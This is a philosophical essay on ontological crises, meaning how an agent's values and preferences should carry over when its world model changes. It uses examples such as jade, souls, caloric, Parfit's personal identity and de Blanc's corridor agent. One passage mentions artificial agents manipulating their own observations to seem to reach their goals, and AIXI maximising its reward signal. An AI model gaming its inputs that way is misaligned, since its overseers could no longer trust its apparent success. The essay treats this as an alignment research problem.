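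De Blanc's agent ranks new state s at least as high as new state t if and only if U₁(s) ≥ U₁(t), and it calculates both utilities by translating the states into the old model. Both methods therefore rank new items by mapping them to a domain that is already ranked.

Dietrich and List let the agent's perception vary but hold fixed the ranking of perceived options and the actual options, as the theorist describes them. But in de Blanc's case, the agent's whole description of the world changes, and only the utilities of the old states stay the same. The agent no longer believes that those states exist and uses them only to assign values to the new ones.

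Because the ranking is fixed, Dietrich and List's theory is closer to the classical theory than it may first appear. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that the weighing relation is itself a preference relation, so a change in salience alters only the preferences derived from that relation. The most fundamental preferences stay the same, as they do for Stigler and Becker. But a change in salience does not have to follow Bayes's rule, so it can reverse a preference repeatedly without any change in the agent's information.

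The two maps also need different kinds of support. A perception function is correct if it describes what the agent takes into account, so the evidence for it is psychological. It can be correct even if the agent is wrong about the drinks. De Blanc's map is correct if it preserves the models' predictions as well as possible. That is a reasonable test of whether two states play similar roles in two models, but states with similar roles need not have the same value.

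The double-ontology formula does not determine how an agent perceives a new option x, so a theorist has to specify p(x) separately. Properties provide a way to do this, because the theorist can check which salient properties x has.

### When nothing corresponds

De Blanc's map gives each new state probabilities over the old states that add up to 1, so every new state has some counterpart. The size of the remaining mismatch could serve as a warning, but de Blanc does not propose a limit beyond which the agent should reject the map.

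Suppose the agent has never reached an end of the corridor, and discovers that the corridor is a ring of identical cells. None of them is at the right end, so a property-based agent that cares only about being there assigns every cell the empty bundle and is indifferent between them. The empty bundles make it clear that the goal has no counterpart in the ring. De Blanc's criterion gives an infinite mismatch for every map, because the old model predicts that the agent will see an end at some cells, which is impossible in the ring. An agent could take this to mean that nothing corresponds. But if the sensor occasionally showed either end by mistake, the mismatch would be finite, and the method would return a best map and a set of utilities, however poor the fit.

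In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes a method for artificial agents that can report a failure directly. It is meant to prevent agents from manipulating their own observations so that they seem to have reached their goals. Because the designer does not know what world model the agent will learn, the utility function begins as a set of specifications for the agent to match to structures in that model. To specify a person, for example, the designer might supply a name, an address, a physical description and some photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent either fails or keeps looking. These specifications work much like tests for properties. Hibbard accepts that they rely on assumptions about the environment, and that the method cannot work if the designer knows nothing about that environment.

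De Blanc's approach also requires some advance knowledge. In practice, he expects programmers to specify a family of possible world models and translate the utility function into all of them before turning the agent on. The agent can then evaluate states in any of these models, but the original problem returns if it needs a model that nobody anticipated. This resembles the classical theory's need for non-zero prior probabilities. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and leaves open how to extend it to continuous models or to agents whose sensors change. He also suggests an alternative in which the agent has a single model with utilities for only some of its states and must generalize to the rest, which is the problem Dietrich and List's properties address.

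### Translating properties

Using properties avoids translating whole states only if the properties' tests still work in the new model. Suppose a theorist defines "at the right end" and "three steps from the left end" only by their extensions in the old corridor. Both properties are then the set containing old cell 4, which doesn't determine whether the new cells belong, just as the set {Ana, Boris} didn't determine whether Ruth did. The theorist could use de Blanc's map to decide, but it would put new cell 5 in both sets. Applying the old weights to properties translated this way gives the same utilities as translating the states. The property-based method differs from de Blanc's only because a property can have a test that also applies to new states.

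An agent that uses properties has to carry tests over to the new model instead of states, which is often much easier. The corridor agent can apply "at the right end" in both models without knowing what became of old cell 2, because both models contain ends. But if a property's test refers to moving atoms and the new model has no atoms, the agent still has to translate the test.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) examine when this is possible. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them by different hidden quantities. They ask when Alice can be sure that her quantity is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers. They assume that once either agent's quantity is known, two sets of observations provide no further information about each other.

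Under this assumption, Alice has her guarantee if and only if she can work out her quantity from either set of observations alone. If she can, the quantity is information that the two sets share, so Bob's quantity must contain it to explain their connection. Otherwise, Bob could use one of the sets as his hidden quantity, and the guarantee would fail. Wentworth and Lorell call a quantity that meets both conditions a natural latent, and prove that approximate versions of the conditions give an approximate guarantee.

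Their example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two widely separated parts of the gas have the same temperature, so either one can be used to determine it. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one part provides no further information about the other. This helps de Blanc's agent when its goal refers to temperature. If the classical and quantum models agree about the relevant observations, the new model must contain enough information to determine the temperature. There is no such guarantee for a goal that refers to the paths of individual atoms.

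The guarantee is limited because natural latents do not always exist, and the interesting ones are usually approximate. It also requires Alice and Bob to agree about the observations in question, but agents often change their world models because the old one made bad predictions. For example, the two corridor models predict different numbers of steps from one end to the other.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a simpler kind of translation, in which each feature of one ontology is a weighted sum of the features of another. For example, the amount of jade in a carving is the amount of jadeite plus the amount of nephrite. If a collector's utility function weights jade at 5 per gram, substituting this sum weights jadeite and nephrite at 5 per gram each. The translation preserves the utility of every carving, but the collector may have wanted only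 one of the two minerals.

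## When a salient property no longer applies

When jade turned out to be two minerals, the collector could still choose among carvings of both. Someone who has always weighed how their actions affect their soul may come to believe that there are no souls, and then none of their options has the property they cared about. The old weighing relation has different implications for these two people, because the collector's property divided into two, while the other person no longer believes theirs applies to anything.

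### Four ways for a property to fail

A property, like being haunted or having a soul, can turn out to apply to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist.

A property can also turn out to be true of everything. A shopper who avoids food with chemicals in it may learn that all food consists of chemicals. A judge who excuses any act with causes outside the person's control may conclude that every act has such causes.

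Some properties turn out to be two different properties, as happened with jade. Hartry Field's example in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) is mass. Newtonian physicists took an object's mass to be the same at every speed, and also to equal its momentum divided by its velocity. In Einstein's theory of relativity, no single quantity has both features. Rest mass stays the same at every speed, while relativistic mass equals momentum divided by velocity and grows as the object speeds up. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field holds that there is no fact about which of these quantities Newtonians meant by "mass", and that the word "partially" referred to both. Physicists have since moved towards using "mass" for rest mass alone, as Brown (2007) reports in *On the concept of mass in relativity*. This change in usage doesn't settle what someone who valued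 mass in Newton's day should value after Einstein.

In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field describes an earlier split, between mass and weight. Before Newton, nobody distinguished an object's mass from its weight, which is the force of gravity on it. The two are almost perfectly correlated at the earth's surface, so how people used "heavier than" doesn't settle which they meant. Field rejects the idea that the phrase stood for nothing, because then nobody before Newton would ever have been right to call one thing heavier than another.

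The voter who had only met candidates with both age and experience could tell the two properties apart, so there may well have been a fact about which one mattered to the voter. A merchant before Newton who wanted heavy goods could not have wanted mass as opposed to weight, because he did not distinguish the two. He may have been disposed to pick one if someone explained the difference, but his choice might have depended on how they explained it.

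Finally, a yes-or-no property can turn out to be a matter of degree. Most people assume that any future person either will or will not be them. Derek Parfit (1971), in *Personal identity*, argues that identity over time is all-or-nothing only in its logic and comes in degrees in its nature. In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit defends the view that a person has a body, thoughts and other experiences, and that the person's existence just consists in these. He compares a person to a bronze statue. Melting the statue destroys it but does not destroy the lump of bronze.

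As Steuwer (2020) explains in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, Parfit thinks that concern about one's own future should depend on psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever their cause, rather than on identity. Connectedness is direct links such as memories, and continuity is overlapping chains of such links. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being ten, although an unbroken chain of memories connects her to her ten-year-old self. Identity therefore splits and comes in degrees.

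Suppose a woman of thirty can pay for a pension or a holiday. She values the pension at 10, because it will benefit her, and the holiday at 5. Then she reads Parfit and concludes that the pensioner she will become is only 30% as connected to her as she is to herself tomorrow. If her concern shrinks in proportion, the pension is worth 3 and she takes the holiday. If 30% is enough for her to care fully, she still chooses the pension. Dietrich and List can represent degrees of connection by several yes-or-no properties, such as "benefits someone at least 30% connected to me". But she has never weighed these properties, and her old ranking of benefits to herself does not determine how she should weigh them.

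It can even be unclear which kind of failure has occurred. General relativity explains gravity by the geometry of space and time. In *The Language of Physics*, McGinn describes three possible reactions: gravity exists but is not a force, gravity is a force that consists in geometry, or there is no gravity. He finds it completely unclear which to adopt. Similarly, someone who learns that the brain does all the thinking could conclude that the soul is the activity of the brain, or that there are no souls, and only the second conclusion makes the property of having a soul empty.

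### Indifference and having no ranking

Suppose a nun has stayed in her convent to save her soul, and saving her soul is the only salient property a way of life can have for her. When she stops believing in souls, no way of life has that property. Staying in the convent and leaving to become a teacher both have the empty bundle, so by Axiom 1 she should be indifferent between them. She should also be indifferent if the only salient property turns out to be true of every option. If the shopper cared only about chemicals, every food would now have the bundle {contains chemicals}, and they would all tie.

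Someone who is indifferent between two lives finds them equally good, while someone with no ranking finds neither at least as good as the other. A small improvement to one option can reveal the difference. If the nun's sister offers her £5 towards the train fare and the money becomes salient, leaving has the bundle {£5} and staying has the empty one. The model then implies that she leaves if she likes money at all, but few people would settle such a question for £5. More plausibly, she has no view yet about how the two lives compare, even after the offer.

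The model produces a tie because every option is at least as good as itself. In the 2013 papers, the empty bundle therefore ties with itself whenever some option has it. The 2016 paper doesn't require this of the weighing relation, so Dietrich and List stipulate the tie when they describe Coco, who doesn't care which fruit he gets unless there is chocolate in the basket. Without the stipulation, Coco would choose nothing, because their formula selects an option only if its bundle is at least as good as every bundle on offer, including its own.

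An agent can also end up with no ranking because it cannot apply its test for a property. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological crisis in humans*, imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its utility function takes as input a list of the everyday objects in its world model. When a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, the utility function receives the wrong kind of input and the robot crashes. The robot then has no ranking of picking up coins and leaving them, which is different from being indifferent. To be indifferent in Dietrich and List's sense, it would have to check its options and find that none of them yields a coin, but it cannot recognize coins among particles and so cannot assign any bundles to its options.

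For convenience, the 2016 paper rules out properties that nothing has and properties that everything has, but this does not avoid the problem. A theorist who stops believing in souls has to take "saves her soul" off the list. The nun then has no salient properties, so her options tie as before. The framework represents her just as it represents Coco when there is no chocolate, although he never cared about the choice and she has lost what she cared about.

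### The ascetic's bed

If only some of the salient properties turn out to be empty, an agent can still rank the options by the others. Suppose the house-hunter who refuses haunted houses also likes gardens. She used to prefer an ordinary house without a garden to a haunted house with one. Now that she no longer believes in ghosts, the houses have the bundles ∅ and {garden}, and she prefers the one with the garden. This reversal is reasonable, because the ghost was her only objection to that house.

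A reversal is more surprising when both options had the lost property. Suppose an ascetic believes he has a soul whichever bed he sleeps in. Let S be the property of including a soul and C be comfort. He ranks {S} above {S, C} because he thinks comfort is bad for a being with a soul, but he ranks {C} above ∅. For example, he gives his dog a cushion because he thinks dogs have no souls and comfort does them only good. The table shows how he ranks two beds.

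| His situation | Hard bed | Soft bed | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes in the soul and has it in mind | {S} | {S, C} | hard |
| Believes in the soul but is not thinking of it | ∅ | {C} | soft |
| No longer believes in the soul | ∅ | {C} | soft |

Losing his belief reverses his preference, although the beds and his weighing relation have not changed. The last two rows agree because, by Axiom 2, it makes no difference whether the soul is salient once neither bed includes one. Losing the belief therefore has the same effect on his preference as forgetting about the soul. An observer who has seen him doze off in an armchair on an evening when he forgot about the soul has some evidence of how he would choose after losing his faith.

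A separable weighing relation prevents this reversal. Adding S to ∅ and {C} gives {S} and {S, C}, so if {S} ranks above {S, C}, then ∅ must rank above {C}. An ascetic with a separable relation therefore keeps choosing the hard bed. Similarly, if a property turns out to be true of everything, adding it to the bundles of two options that both lacked it cannot change their order.

Whether he is better off with this protection depends on why he chose the hard bed. If he dislikes comfort for its own sake, he should keep the bed. But if he avoided comfort only to protect his soul, he is now uncomfortable for no reason.

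Separability does not guarantee that he keeps the hard bed if the theorist lists the properties differently. Suppose the list includes "corrupts the soul", which he believes is true only of the soft bed, and that comfort has a weight of 1 and corrupting the soul a weight of −10. The hard bed scores 0 throughout, while the soft bed scores −9 before he loses his belief and 1 afterwards, so he changes beds. The weights are additive and therefore separable, but he still switches because the two beds differed in the lost property, as the two houses did.

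### Crises in people

Wei Dai thinks people are in much the same position as the robot. In the everyday picture of the world, oneself, other people and inanimate matter are basic kinds of thing, and a person's pain is like a label attached to that person. Physics has no such labels, so to translate their values into physics, people would have to decide which patterns of particles count as pain and which count as themselves.

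People avoid this problem by keeping the everyday picture and the values that go with it, and consulting physics only where it improves a prediction. A doctor can prescribe a painkiller without deciding what pain consists of. The everyday tests for the properties still apply, so the weighing relation compares the same bundles as before. Wei Dai doubts that this would still work if people could make many copies of themselves or merge their minds. If two copies of a woman wake up tomorrow and only one can have her savings, the everyday test for "benefits me" gives her no clear answer.

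*Ontological crisis*, an entry in the LessWrong community's wiki, gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Wei Dai considers this a mild case at most, because a world of gods, people and matter is not very different from the same world without the gods. But how mild it is also depends on the believer's weighing relation. One reader of *Ontological crisis in humans* points out that a believer might put avoiding God's displeasure before everything else. When that property no longer applies, considerations that had only broken ties decide every choice. Few believers can have such strict priorities, since most sometimes do things they think God forbids.

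### Falling back on deeper reasons

When a property no longer applies, a person can ask why it mattered. If the ascetic looked after his soul because he wanted to be a kind person, he can judge beds, meals and work by whether they make him kinder.

Dietrich and List's model already contains part of this repair. If kindness was on the list of properties all along, the weighing relation may already rank bundles that include it, and kindness only has to become salient. But the relation does not record that one property mattered because of another, so transferring the soul's importance to kindness is an addition to the model.

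The deeper reason may disappear along with the property. An ascetic who looked after his soul for the sake of happiness after death can no longer appeal to the afterlife either. He can look for a still deeper reason, perhaps that he simply wants to be happy, but the deeper the reason, the less it has to do with his old way of life.

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, imagines people who like warmth, come to believe that heat is a fluid called caloric, and conclude that they value caloric. Then they learn that caloric doesn't exist. He thinks they should go back to their original feeling about warmth instead of looking for the nearest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. Someone who believes that goodness is whatever God commands, and then loses faith in God, can likewise go back to the moral feelings that came before the theory.

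The article also gives a strong reason not to go back. Some of the values people most want to keep arose partly from beliefs they may now think are false. Christian theology, for example, helped inspire opposition to slavery. If people discarded every value with a mistaken belief in its history, they might lose the conviction that everyone has equal rights.

A defender of this repair can distinguish how someone came to hold a value from why they hold it now. Someone may have learned to value equality from a sermon and now value it for itself. Dietrich and List's model handles this case well because it represents which properties are salient, not how they became salient. If equality is salient in its own right, it stays in the person's bundles when God is removed from them. This reply doesn't cover someone who still values equality only because God commands it.

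Sometimes a preference has no deeper reason behind it. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are born feeling that they should obey an all-knowing Hive Queen, and who begin to suspect that she doesn't know everything. They did not reason their way to this feeling, so they have no earlier reasoning to revisit. They could instead accept commands from a queen who merely knows a great deal.

### The nearest thing to a soul

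The aliens treat the all-knowing queen as a role that someone else can fill. David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) develops a general method for defining terms by their roles, based on an idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. To define "soul", we write everything the old theory claims about souls as a single sentence and replace the word "soul" with a variable. The result might be "x thinks, x holds a person's character, and x survives death". The soul is then whatever single thing makes the sentence true.

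Lewis says a term names nothing if nothing fits its description, as with phlogiston. But he allows that it might name the thing that comes closest, "if it comes near enough". If a soul is supposed to think, hold a person's character and survive death, the brain does the first two but not the third. Whether there are souls then depends on whether meeting two of the three conditions is near enough.

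Yudkowsky defends a similar principle for values, which is that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. Suppose people want the world to be warm, and then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Heat still exists, he argues, and is made of moving particles, just as a sock is made of threads. Someone who despairs because there is "really" no heat is, in his view, making the value judgement that heat is worth having only if it is a basic ingredient of the universe. Under his default, someone who preferred warm summers to cold ones will still prefer them.

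Heat is an easy case, because the motion of particles does almost everything that people expected heat to do. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) complains that discussions of the subject usually choose examples whose resolution is moderately obvious. Lewis suggests that when a theory is slightly wrong, we can treat a weaker version of it as the one that defines the term. The soul is a harder case, because there is more than one way to weaken the theory of it. If we drop the claim that the soul survives death, the soul is the brain. If we keep that claim and drop the claim that the soul thinks, the soul might be the memory of the person in other people's minds. Sleeping in the soft bed would not harm the ascetic's brain, but it might damage his reputation for holiness.

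Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, agrees that nothing seems to decide which assumptions belong to a term's definition. He argues that this is normally harmless because it rarely makes the term's reference indeterminate. For the ascetic it is not harmless, since the brain and his reputation favour different beds. A causal theory of reference would not need a list of assumptions, because a word would refer to whatever originally caused people to use it. But Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, notes the usual complaint that this makes successful reference too easy. Whatever first led people to talk about souls would count as the soul, however unlike a soul it was. Hao tries to combine the two approaches by using descriptions of causes that remain true when the theory changes.

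Even a clear nearest candidate may not be worth caring about. A reader of the article asks whether you should bring lemonade to someone who wants orange juice when there is none. Yudkowsky admits that consistency does not settle the matter, since someone who has stopped caring about warmth and sees no reason to start again is as consistent as someone who now values the motion of particles. He is appealing to people who are still confused and have not yet become either, and he thinks they will find it more sensible to keep their values than to end up caring about nothing. This appeal is reasonable in the case of heat, but it has less force for the nun if the best replacement for her soul is her brain, because she did not enter a convent to protect her brain.

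In Dietrich and List's model, a property can be any test that an option either passes or fails. If the agent defined the property from the start as "includes whatever does the thinking", the brain passes the test and nothing needs repair. Otherwise, accepting the nearest candidate adds to the model, which has no measure of how close an option comes to passing.

### Rankings that hold under every successor

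Lewis holds that when two things fit a role equally well, the term names neither of them. On this view, no carving would be jade, and if the jade collector cared only about jade, he would be indifferent between jadeite and soapstone. Field's approach avoids this result. He says that one object is definitely heavier than another, in the pre-Newtonian sense, if it has both more mass and more weight. If an object on the moon has more mass but less weight than one on earth, there is no fact about which is heavier.

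The collector can likewise keep only the rankings that hold no matter which mineral he cares about. Suppose he has four carvings to choose from.

| Carving | Material | If only jadeite counts | If only nephrite counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | both minerals | has the property | has the property |
| Ring | jadeite | has the property | lacks it |
| Bowl | nephrite | lacks it | has the property |
| Lamp | soapstone | lacks it | lacks it |

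Under this rule, x ≿ y holds only if it holds in both of the last two columns. The box is at least as good as the ring either way, while the ring is at least as good as the box only if nephrite doesn't count. The collector therefore prefers the box to the ring and, by similar reasoning, to the bowl. He prefers all three to the lamp. The ring and the bowl are unranked relative to each other, but the other five comparisons still hold. The same five hold if he also allows for the possibility that either mineral is enough, or that a carving must contain both.

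The ring and the bowl are not tied. Suppose there is a second jadeite ring with finer carving, and he cares about carving, though less than about jade. He prefers the second ring to the first, but neither ranks above or below the bowl, because the bowl is still better than both if only nephrite counts.

This gap could leave him worse off. If he may choose either of two unranked options, he may swap the fine ring for the bowl and then the bowl for the plain ring, ending up with a worse ring than he started with. He can avoid this by remembering that he gave up the fine ring and refusing the second swap, but that is a further rule about how to choose when there are gaps.

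More seriously, the rule depends on a list of successors that may never be complete. Field points out that after Newton separated mass from weight, Einstein separated two kinds of mass, and that physicists may yet find distinctions we miss. Adding a successor to the list can remove judgements that one option is at least as good as another, but it can't add any. If the collector admits odd candidates, such as "jadeite mined on a Tuesday", some comparisons will fail for no good reason, so he has to decide which successors are serious without guidance from the rule. Still, the box has every serious successor so far and the lamp has none, so that comparison holds until someone proposes a successor that the lamp has and the box lacks.

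Dietrich and List's model can represent the resulting gaps. They concentrate on complete preferences but note that their approach also allows incomplete ones, and that an agent who cannot compare two bundles cannot compare the options that have them. But the rule that produces the gaps is an addition to their model, which does not require a ranking to hold under several versions of a property.

### Valuing experiences instead

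Another repair is to value what one perceives or feels, which may stay the same when theories about its causes change. Water that felt warm to someone who believed in caloric still feels warm to someone who believes in particles. A reader of Yudkowsky's article argues that heat as people experience it is more basic than heat as physicists describe it, because physicists keep changing their description.

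Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI works this way. It always tries to maximize the reward it receives through an input channel. De Blanc rejects this approach for artificial agents because their builders care about more than the reward signal, but he adds that humans and other animals rely partly on a similar kind of reinforcement learning.

People are both the agents and their own builders, so nobody else's purposes are at stake when they value an experience. But most people care about more than experiences. In Yudkowsky's example, you want your friends to be happy and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they were. Valuing the belief instead would replace that value with a different one. The repair preserves the original value only where the experience was what mattered, as when someone just wants a warm bath.

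Basing value on experiences may not avoid this problem either. Pain is one of Wei Dai's main examples of something that has no obvious counterpart in physics. A person can usually tell whether they are in pain, but they need some account of what pain is to decide whether an unfamiliar animal or a copy of a mind is in pain. This approach therefore works best for one's own familiar experiences, where the problem was unlikely to arise anyway.

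In Dietrich and List's terms, "feels warm" is a property like any other. If it was already salient, the agent can keep using it unchanged. If the agent instead cared about warmth in the world, transferring that property's weight to the feeling of warmth is an addition to the model.

### Forming new values

The old values may also fail to determine how to rank the new options, in which case the agent has to form new values. Wei Dai considers it a serious possibility that human values have no acceptable translation into a better picture of the world. Many people dislike arbitrariness in morality, so they would accept only a principled translation, and evolution may have put our everyday picture together too haphazardly to permit one. A reader replies that the problem is having too many possible translations. If the robot's new goal only has to make it collect change in its old surroundings,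 a great many goals will do. Both could be right, since there could be many translations and no principled way to choose between them.

Another reader of the post describes forming new values or something close to it. After he stopped believing that the universe has a meaning, he was depressed for about two weeks and saw no point in existing. He then concluded that he cares about things because his genes and brain make him care, and that this was good enough. He says he now loves life and is better off than before.

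His depression is hard to explain with a separable weighing relation. If he ranked a meaningful life with friends above one without them, separability implies that friends should still have counted in favour of a life without meaning. If instead his friends had mattered only in a meaningful universe, the model can explain his depression but can't easily explain his recovery, because the universe was still without meaning. Either his weighing relation changed, or some other property became salient, perhaps that of being something he happens to love. One person's recollection can't show which of these happened, or whether he had simply been upset and got over it.

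Dietrich and List's model allows for new values but doesn't explain how an agent acquires them. They say that an agent forms preferences partly by "taking on a weighing relation in the first place". Their theorems, however, apply only once the agent has such a relation, so they don't provide a rule for forming a new one.

Losing one property does not make every ranking negotiable, so a critic can sometimes still say that an agent who forms new values has gone wrong. If the ascetic starts to be cruel to his dog after losing his faith, a friend can point out that he always cared about the dog's comfort and never thought it had a soul. The old relation still ranks those options, but it gives less guidance to the nun if her soul was all she cared about in choosing how to live. She may have to try teaching for a year to find out what she thinks of it, and what she comes to value may depend partly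 on what the year is like.
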